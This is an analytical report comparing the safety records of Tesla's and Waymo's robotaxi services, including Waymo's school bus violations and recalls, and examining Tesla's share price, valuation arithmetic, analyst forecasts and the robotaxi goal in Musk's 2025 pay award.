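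Waymo's safety advantage has also lasted as its fleet has grown. At 127 million miles, it reported 80% fewer injury crashes and 91% fewer serious ones than the human benchmark. At 271 million, the figures were 82% and 95%. In Atlanta, a newer market with a different road layout, Waymo had 86% fewer injury crashes over 5.4 million miles. Tesla would need a similar record to show that it can grow safely.

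### School buses and flooded roads

Waymo's cars have also made dangerous mistakes that hardly affect its crash statistics. Texas drivers must stop when a school bus stops to let children on or off. By late November 2025, Austin's school district had counted 19 illegal passes of stopped buses by Waymo cars that school year. Waymo changed its software that month, but the district reported more violations afterwards, and in December Waymo announced a recall. A remote agent's wrong answer also contributed to at least one violation, according to Senator Markey's report.

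In 2026 Waymo issued another recall because its cars could drive onto flooded roads. Such recalls usually mean sending new software to the cars instead of taking them to a garage.

Crash data leaves out violations that don't cause a crash, such as illegally passing a stopped school bus or the speeding in school zones that a petitioner has alleged against Tesla. Comparing how often Waymo's cars and human drivers illegally pass school buses would require knowing how many stopped buses each encountered, and neither figure is public. But Waymo's 19 violations in one city within a few months, followed by a fix that didn't work, are a poor record for a company that promises to follow the rules more reliably than people do.

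These failures are also more likely than a human driver's mistakes to recur across a fleet. Every Waymo runs much the same software, so if one car misjudges a stopped bus or standing water, others probably will too. A successful fix also reaches all of them quickly, but a rare and lethal situation, such as deep water on a fast road, might occur many times before the company finds the fault. Waymo's low injury rate shows that such cases have been uncommon so far, but its software may still contain more of these faults.

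### Injuries per mile

Tesla's injury crash rate over its short driverless record looks similar to Waymo's. Its cars had one injury crash in 3.1 million miles, or 0.3 per million, if the Dallas pothole incident is counted and Tesla's report of no others by 18 October is accurate. Waymo's rate is 0.5 per million in Austin and 0.7 overall. Because Tesla's figure is based on a single case, its true rate could be anywhere from almost zero to 1.8 per million. That range includes Waymo's rates but is below the 2.9 that Tesla estimates for human drivers.

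Tesla's driverless cars probably injure people less often than the average human driver. This is less certain than the conclusion about Waymo, because it depends on Tesla's own human benchmark and on a count that one or two late revisions could change. Tesla took five months to correct the reported severity of one crash. Three more injury crashes would raise the rate to 1.3 per million and extend the range to 3.3, above the human figure.

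Tesla's higher rate of minor crashes doesn't contradict this, because many are scrapes that injure nobody. They may still indicate weaker perception or clumsier manoeuvring, and the damage costs money to repair.

Serious injuries are so rare that Tesla has not yet driven enough miles to show much about its rate. The Austin benchmark for human drivers is 0.17 per million miles, so a company needs about 18 million miles without a serious injury to be 95% confident that its rate is lower. Tesla announced 10 million autonomous miles on 2 December 2026, perhaps two million of them with monitors. At its recent pace, it could reach 18 million driverless miles between February and April 2027, but a serious crash before then would increase the number of miles it needs.

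## What Tesla's share price assumes

Investors valued Tesla's robotaxis highly long before the cars had much of a safety record. On 16 December 2025, when Tesla had about 30 of them in Austin, its shares closed at a record $489.88. Open Magazine's *Why Tesla Stock Is Soaring Even as Car Sales Slide* (2025) put the company's value at about $1.63 trillion, although its global car deliveries had fallen by 13% and its US sales in November were the weakest in nearly four years.

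Tesla's share price depended heavily on investors' hopes for robotaxis, not just on current car sales. Reuters' *Tesla shares jump as Musk confirms driverless robotaxi testing* (2025) noted that much of the value also depended on hopes for Tesla's humanoid robots, while electric cars still brought in most of the company's revenue and profit.

### The price before and after the record

The shares had been almost as high a year earlier, before Tesla had a robotaxi service. SHARE (2025), a Canadian investor group that opposed Musk's pay award, gives a peak of $479.86 in late 2024. Reuters linked that rise to hopes that the Trump administration would loosen the rules for self-driving cars. By April 2025 the price had more than halved. investingLive's *Tesla hits record high as robotaxi optimism outweighs EV sales headwinds* (2025) attributes a 36% drop in the first quarter to falling deliveries,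 lower car revenue and a backlash against Musk's politics.

In 2026, Tesla's shares fell until late July, partly recovered, and then dropped again in December. The June price comes from StockStory's *Why Is Tesla (TSLA) Stock Rocketing Higher Today* (2026), the September price from Ryder's *Tesla (NASDAQ:TSLA) Stock Price Down 1.8%* (2026), and the latest prices from Moadel (2026), who wrote for the financial site 24/7 Wall St. the day after the December fall.

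| Date | Share price | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | $479.86 | SHARE |
| 8 April 2025 | $221.86 | SHARE |
| 10 September 2025 | $347.79 | SHARE |
| 16 December 2025 | $489.88 | Open Magazine |
| 8 June 2026 (afternoon) | $409.76 | StockStory |
| Late July 2026 | About $325 | Estimated from CTV News |
| 11 September 2026 | $365.44 | Ryder |
| 4 December 2026 | $410.65 | Moadel |
| 7 December 2026 | $368.12 | Moadel |

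The July figure is an estimate. Tesla's shares ended 2025 at about $450, had fallen nearly 17% by the July earnings call, and were down another 13% the following afternoon.

Tesla's record closing price still appears to stand. The shares started 2026 about $40 below it, and the highest later price in the table is $79 below it. On 7 December they were 25% below the record, making Tesla worth about $1.2 trillion if the number of shares hasn't changed.

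Tesla's shares reached their record while car deliveries were falling, and had lost more than a quarter of their value by the summer of 2026, when deliveries recovered. Tesla delivered 480,126 vehicles in the second quarter of that year, 25% more than a year earlier, according to StockStory's *Tesla (TSLA) Shares Skyrocket, What You Need To Know* (2026). This pattern fits the view that investors care more about Tesla's future products than about its cars.

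### What 166 times earnings means

In July 2026, Tesla's shares traded at more than 166 times forecast earnings, CTV News reported. Buyers were therefore paying more than $166 for each dollar of profit that analysts expected over the coming year. At the share price before the July fall, that ratio implies that analysts expected a profit of about $2.25 a share, or roughly $7.5 billion for the whole company.

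If Tesla eventually trades at 25 times its profit, a fairly generous ratio for a mature company, it would have to earn about $50 billion a year to be worth the same as in July. But investors also want a return for waiting. At 8% a year for ten years, Tesla's value would have to more than double, and its annual profit would have to reach about $107 billion, 14 times what analysts expected for the coming year.

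Open Magazine gave a price-to-earnings ratio of 318 for Tesla's record share price in December 2025. It probably used past profit rather than forecasts, so the shares had not become half as expensive by July. Tesla's later results made them look more expensive again. Its third-quarter profit of $787 million is equivalent to about $3.1 billion a year, and the share price on 7 December valued the company at about 390 times that.

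### How the shares moved on robotaxi news

Tesla's shares rose about 8% on the first trading day after the Austin launch in June 2025. On 15 December 2025, after Musk confirmed that Tesla was testing cars with nobody inside, they rose as much as 4.9%. Seth Goldstein, an analyst at the research firm Morningstar, told Reuters that the market was "cheering the progress". The shares rose about 4% on 22 January 2026, the day driverless rides began.

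Robotaxi news probably caused some of these rises, but other news may have contributed. On the same December day, Dan Ives of Wedbush published a forecast that Tesla's value would reach $2 trillion. On the day of the first driverless rides, Musk told the World Economic Forum in Davos that Tesla would probably sell humanoid robots to the public by the end of 2027.

StockStory attributed a gain of about 5% in Tesla's shares on 8 June 2026 mainly to the start of driverless service in Austin that weekend, but the dates don't fit. Tesla had announced the expansion of that service on 3 June, and some customers had been getting driverless rides since January. JPMorgan had also upgraded the shares the previous Friday, and new figures showed Tesla's sales in China up 22.5%.

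On 6 July the shares gained about 6% as Tesla opened in Miami, but it had also just reported strong deliveries. In August they rose 4% on a day with news of both a permit for robotaxis in Las Vegas and the European launch of Tesla's electric lorry. Moadel (2026), in *Tesla Rallies 4% on Europe Semi Launch and Las Vegas Robotaxi Permits*, pointed out that two other companies had received the same permit and their shares barely moved. Perhaps the lorry mattered more, or perhaps a robotaxi permit is worth more to a company whose value depends heavily on robotaxis.

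Large moves are also common. StockStory counted 18 of more than 5% in the year to June, or about one every 14 trading days. Tesla produces robotaxi news most weeks, so some of it will coincide with a large rise by chance. A reporter who starts from the rise will usually find news to explain it. A better test would be to choose the events in advance, include the disappointing ones, and compare Tesla's shares with the rest of the market each time.

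Tesla's shares fell 13% in July 2026 after an earnings call in which the company set no new targets for expansion. This was the clearest case of investor disappointment, though investors were also reacting to the rest of the quarterly results. CTV News said the robotaxi update had likely contributed to the fall, and Barclays analysts wrote that Tesla still had to show its robotaxi capabilities were improving quickly.

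Tesla's share price is hardest to interpret in autumn 2026. Tesla added hundreds of robotaxis, yet its shares were less than 1% higher on 7 December than on 11 September. In between, they rose and fell with the prospect of a merger with SpaceX, Musk's rocket and AI company. They gained nearly 14% after Musk confirmed the talks on 20 October (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Elon Musk's dream to consolidate his business empire hit a wall*). Tesla held its earnings call on 21 October and published its first robotaxi safety report on 22 October, so nobody can say how much of the gain came from each of the three events.

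The talks ended on 7 December and the shares lost 10%. *Wall Street Schluss* (2026), a German market report, describes a widening sell-off in AI shares that day, so the fall again had a second cause.

A share price should move only when news differs from what investors already expected, so the flat price doesn't mean that investors thought the larger fleet was worthless. If they had expected Tesla to add a thousand robotaxis by December, it could add them without moving the price. Tesla's falling profit may also have cancelled out some of the good news.

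### What forecasters mean by a trillion dollars

Forecasts for driverless taxis often involve trillions of dollars, but the figures measure different things. Revenue is what customers pay, profit is what remains after costs, and a company's value is what investors would pay for all its future profits. Musk forecast trillions in revenue, according to a New York Times passage that Gizmodo quotes. Most of the other large figures are Ives's forecasts of Tesla's value.

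His forecasts also rose with the share price. In June 2025 he called a $2 trillion market value by the end of 2026 a "bull case", meaning what could happen if nearly everything went well (Hetzner, 2025, *Tesla bulls have been waiting years for this day*). Six months later, $2 trillion was his ordinary forecast and $3 trillion was his bull case (Sen, 2025, *Tesla Could Hit A $2 Trillion Market Cap By 2026*). Stocktwits' *Tesla's Self-Driving Ambitions Could Add $1 Trillion To Valuation In 2026* reports his estimate for self-driving alone.

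| Forecaster | Amount | What it measures | Date it applies to | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | Trillions | Revenue from driverless taxis | None given | Gizmodo |
| Dan Ives, June 2025 | $2 trillion | Value of all of Tesla, bull case | End of 2026 | Hetzner |
| Dan Ives, December 2025 | $2 trillion, or $3 trillion in a bull case | Value of all of Tesla | End of 2026 | Sen |
| Dan Ives, December 2025 | $800 a share, or about $2.7 trillion | Value of all of Tesla, as a possible peak | 2026 | Gizmodo |
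| Dan Ives, on CNBC | $1 trillion | Value that self-driving adds to Tesla | 2026 | Stocktwits |
| Rajat Gupta, JPMorgan | $320 billion | Tesla's yearly robotaxi revenue | 2035 | Duprey |

Tesla's shares would have to rise by more than 60% from their 7 December close for the company to reach a market value of $2 trillion by the end of 2026. Wedbush had also expected Tesla to have robotaxis in 30 US cities during 2026, and it had them in six by early September.

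Confusing revenue with value leads to large errors. A robotaxi company that keeps 20% of its revenue as profit and trades at 25 times profit is worth five times its yearly revenue. It would be worth $5 trillion with $1 trillion of revenue, and would need only $200 billion of revenue to be worth $1 trillion. On the same assumptions, Gupta's forecast would make Tesla's robotaxi business worth $1.6 trillion in 2035, or about $800 billion today to an investor who wants an 8% annual return.

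Michael Tyndall, an analyst at HSBC, doubted that revenue would come close to Musk's figure. Gizmodo quotes him as saying that even hundreds of billions of dollars in revenue would require many people to give up their own vehicles, which he thought unlikely to happen soon.

The arithmetic mostly supports Gupta. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year. At today's ride-hailing fare of about $2.80 a mile, robotaxis would need to carry 11% of those miles to earn $1 trillion in revenue, and few people would pay that fare for every trip they now drive themselves. At $1 a mile, many more might switch, but robotaxis would need 31% of the miles. Gupta's $320 billion would require 4% at the higher fare and 10% at the lower one.

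Some of the revenue would come from other countries, and cheap rides would attract people who can't drive, so the true shares could be lower. But a company still has to cut fares to persuade people to give up their cars, and each cut means it must sell more miles to earn the same revenue.

### How many cars $1 trillion would require

At 25 times the $7.5 billion that analysts expected in July, Tesla's existing business would be worth about $190 billion. That leaves roughly $1 trillion of its value on 7 December for everything investors hope it will do later. If robotaxis had to justify all of it, the number of cars Tesla would need is:

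cars = value ÷ (yearly profit per car × ratio of value to profit)

If each car earns a profit of $20,000 a year and the market values Tesla at 25 times earnings, each car adds $500,000 to Tesla's value, so $1 trillion requires two million cars. The table shows the results for other profits and multiples.

| Yearly profit per car | 15 times profit | 25 times profit | 40 times profit |
|---|---|---|---|
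| $8,000 | 8.3 million | 5 million | 3.1 million |
| $20,000 | 3.3 million | 2 million | 1.3 million |
| $80,000 | 830,000 | 500,000 | 310,000 |

The top and bottom rows roughly match the earlier estimates of profit per car at half the ordinary fare and at the full fare, if each car takes up a tenth of a remote worker's time. Neither estimate includes the cost of developing the software or running the company, so $80,000 is probably too high for a long-run average.

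Tesla had about 1,800 robotaxis on the Texas register in late November 2026. Two million is about 1,100 times that number, and even the smallest number in the table is about 170 times as large. The gap was far wider in December 2025, when Tesla had 30 cars in Austin and a higher share price.

These numbers would also be right only if Tesla already had the cars. If it needs ten years to build the fleet and investors want a return of 8% a year, the robotaxi business must be worth about $2.2 trillion by then, which would require 4.3 million cars instead of two million.

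Tesla could build two million cars in little more than a year at its present rate of production, and at $30,000 each they would cost $60 billion. Finding passengers looks harder. If each car drives 87,600 miles a year, and drives 1.71 miles in total for every paid mile, the fleet would need about 100 billion paid miles a year, or 3% of all US driving. Tesla would have to win all of that business in competition with Waymo and others.

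Robotaxis don't have to justify the whole trillion, because investors also hope for profits from Optimus, Tesla's humanoid robot, and from energy storage and software subscriptions. If these products account for half of the trillion, Tesla needs one million robotaxis instead of two. Nobody can read the split from the share price, so Tesla's supporters can answer doubts about robotaxis by assigning more of the value to Optimus. Optimus would then have to justify hundreds of billions of dollars, and it is less proven as a business than the robotaxis.

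### The million robotaxis in Musk's pay award

One million is also the number of robotaxis in Musk's pay award, which shareholders approved on 6 November 2025 with about 77% of the votes cast for or against. The terms are in Tesla's *Form 8-K* (2025). The award consists of about 424 million shares in 12 equal parts, and Musk can earn them over ten years from 3 September 2025. Each part requires Tesla to reach a certain value and a certain number of operational goals:

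- For the first part, Tesla must be worth $2 trillion and meet any one of 12 goals.
- For each further part, it must reach a higher value and meet one more goal.
- For the last part, it must be worth $8.5 trillion and meet all 12.

One of the goals is "1 Million Robotaxis in Commercial Operation". To meet it, Tesla must average at least a million robotaxis in service per day over three consecutive months, with no human driver in the vehicle. The definition doesn't mention a monitor in another seat. It covers cars operated "by or on behalf of" Tesla, which may leave room for customers' own cars. The other goals include a million robots, ten million subscriptions to Full Self-Driving, and annual profits of up to $400 billion before interest, tax and certain other costs.

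Musk could earn 11 of the 12 parts of his award without Tesla deploying a million robotaxis. Gizmodo wrote that he won't get the whole award without them, which is true except in two cases. If something outside Tesla's control, such as a new law, seriously hinders the robotaxi goal or certain others, he can earn shares from September 2028 based on the company's value alone. The operational goals also no longer apply if another company takes control of Tesla.

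The target is ambitious but not absurd. Tesla would have to double its fleet of 1,800 cars about nine times by mid-2035, or once every 11 months. The fleet has grown much faster than that since the summer, but doubling 1,800 cars takes far fewer new customers than doubling 500,000. A pay target shows what the board is willing to reward, not whether it expects Tesla to get there.

### Whether the small fleet meant the shares were overpriced

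A share price reflects what investors expect over many years, so Tesla could have had 30 robotaxis and still deserved a high price. That price could make sense even to an investor who thought the robotaxi plan would probably fail. If Tesla had a 10% chance of being worth $10 trillion in today's money and a 90% chance of being worth $250 billion, its expected value would be about $1.2 trillion, close to its market value on 7 December.

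In December 2025, Morningstar valued Tesla's shares at $300, Mizuho at $530 and Wedbush at $600, according to Open Magazine. Their analysts knew about the same small fleet but disagreed about how fast it would grow and how much each car would earn, neither of which could be predicted from the number of cars in Austin.

Fleet size still matters, because a company that starts with fewer cars has more left to prove. Tesla's software has to work without monitors in many more cities, regulators have to accept the Cybercab, people have to take far more taxi rides than they do now, and competition must not push fares down to cost. If each of these had an 80% chance and they were independent, the chance of all four would be 41%. They are linked, since better software would help with both regulators and customers, so the chance might be somewhat higher. Tesla has repeatedly missed its own targets,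 which is a reason to use lower odds for each.

By December 2026, Tesla's shares were 25% below their record, and the company had shown it could run hundreds of cars without monitors. That makes the robotaxi part of the price easier to justify than it was a year earlier. The rest of the business looks weaker, and BNP Paribas has downgraded the shares because of their valuation and how fast Tesla is spending cash, Moadel reports.

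Small changes in the odds can still move the price a lot. In the two-outcome example, cutting the chance of success from 10% to 5% lowers Tesla's value by 40%, to about $740 billion. Raising it to 15% increases the value to about $1.7 trillion, slightly above the record.
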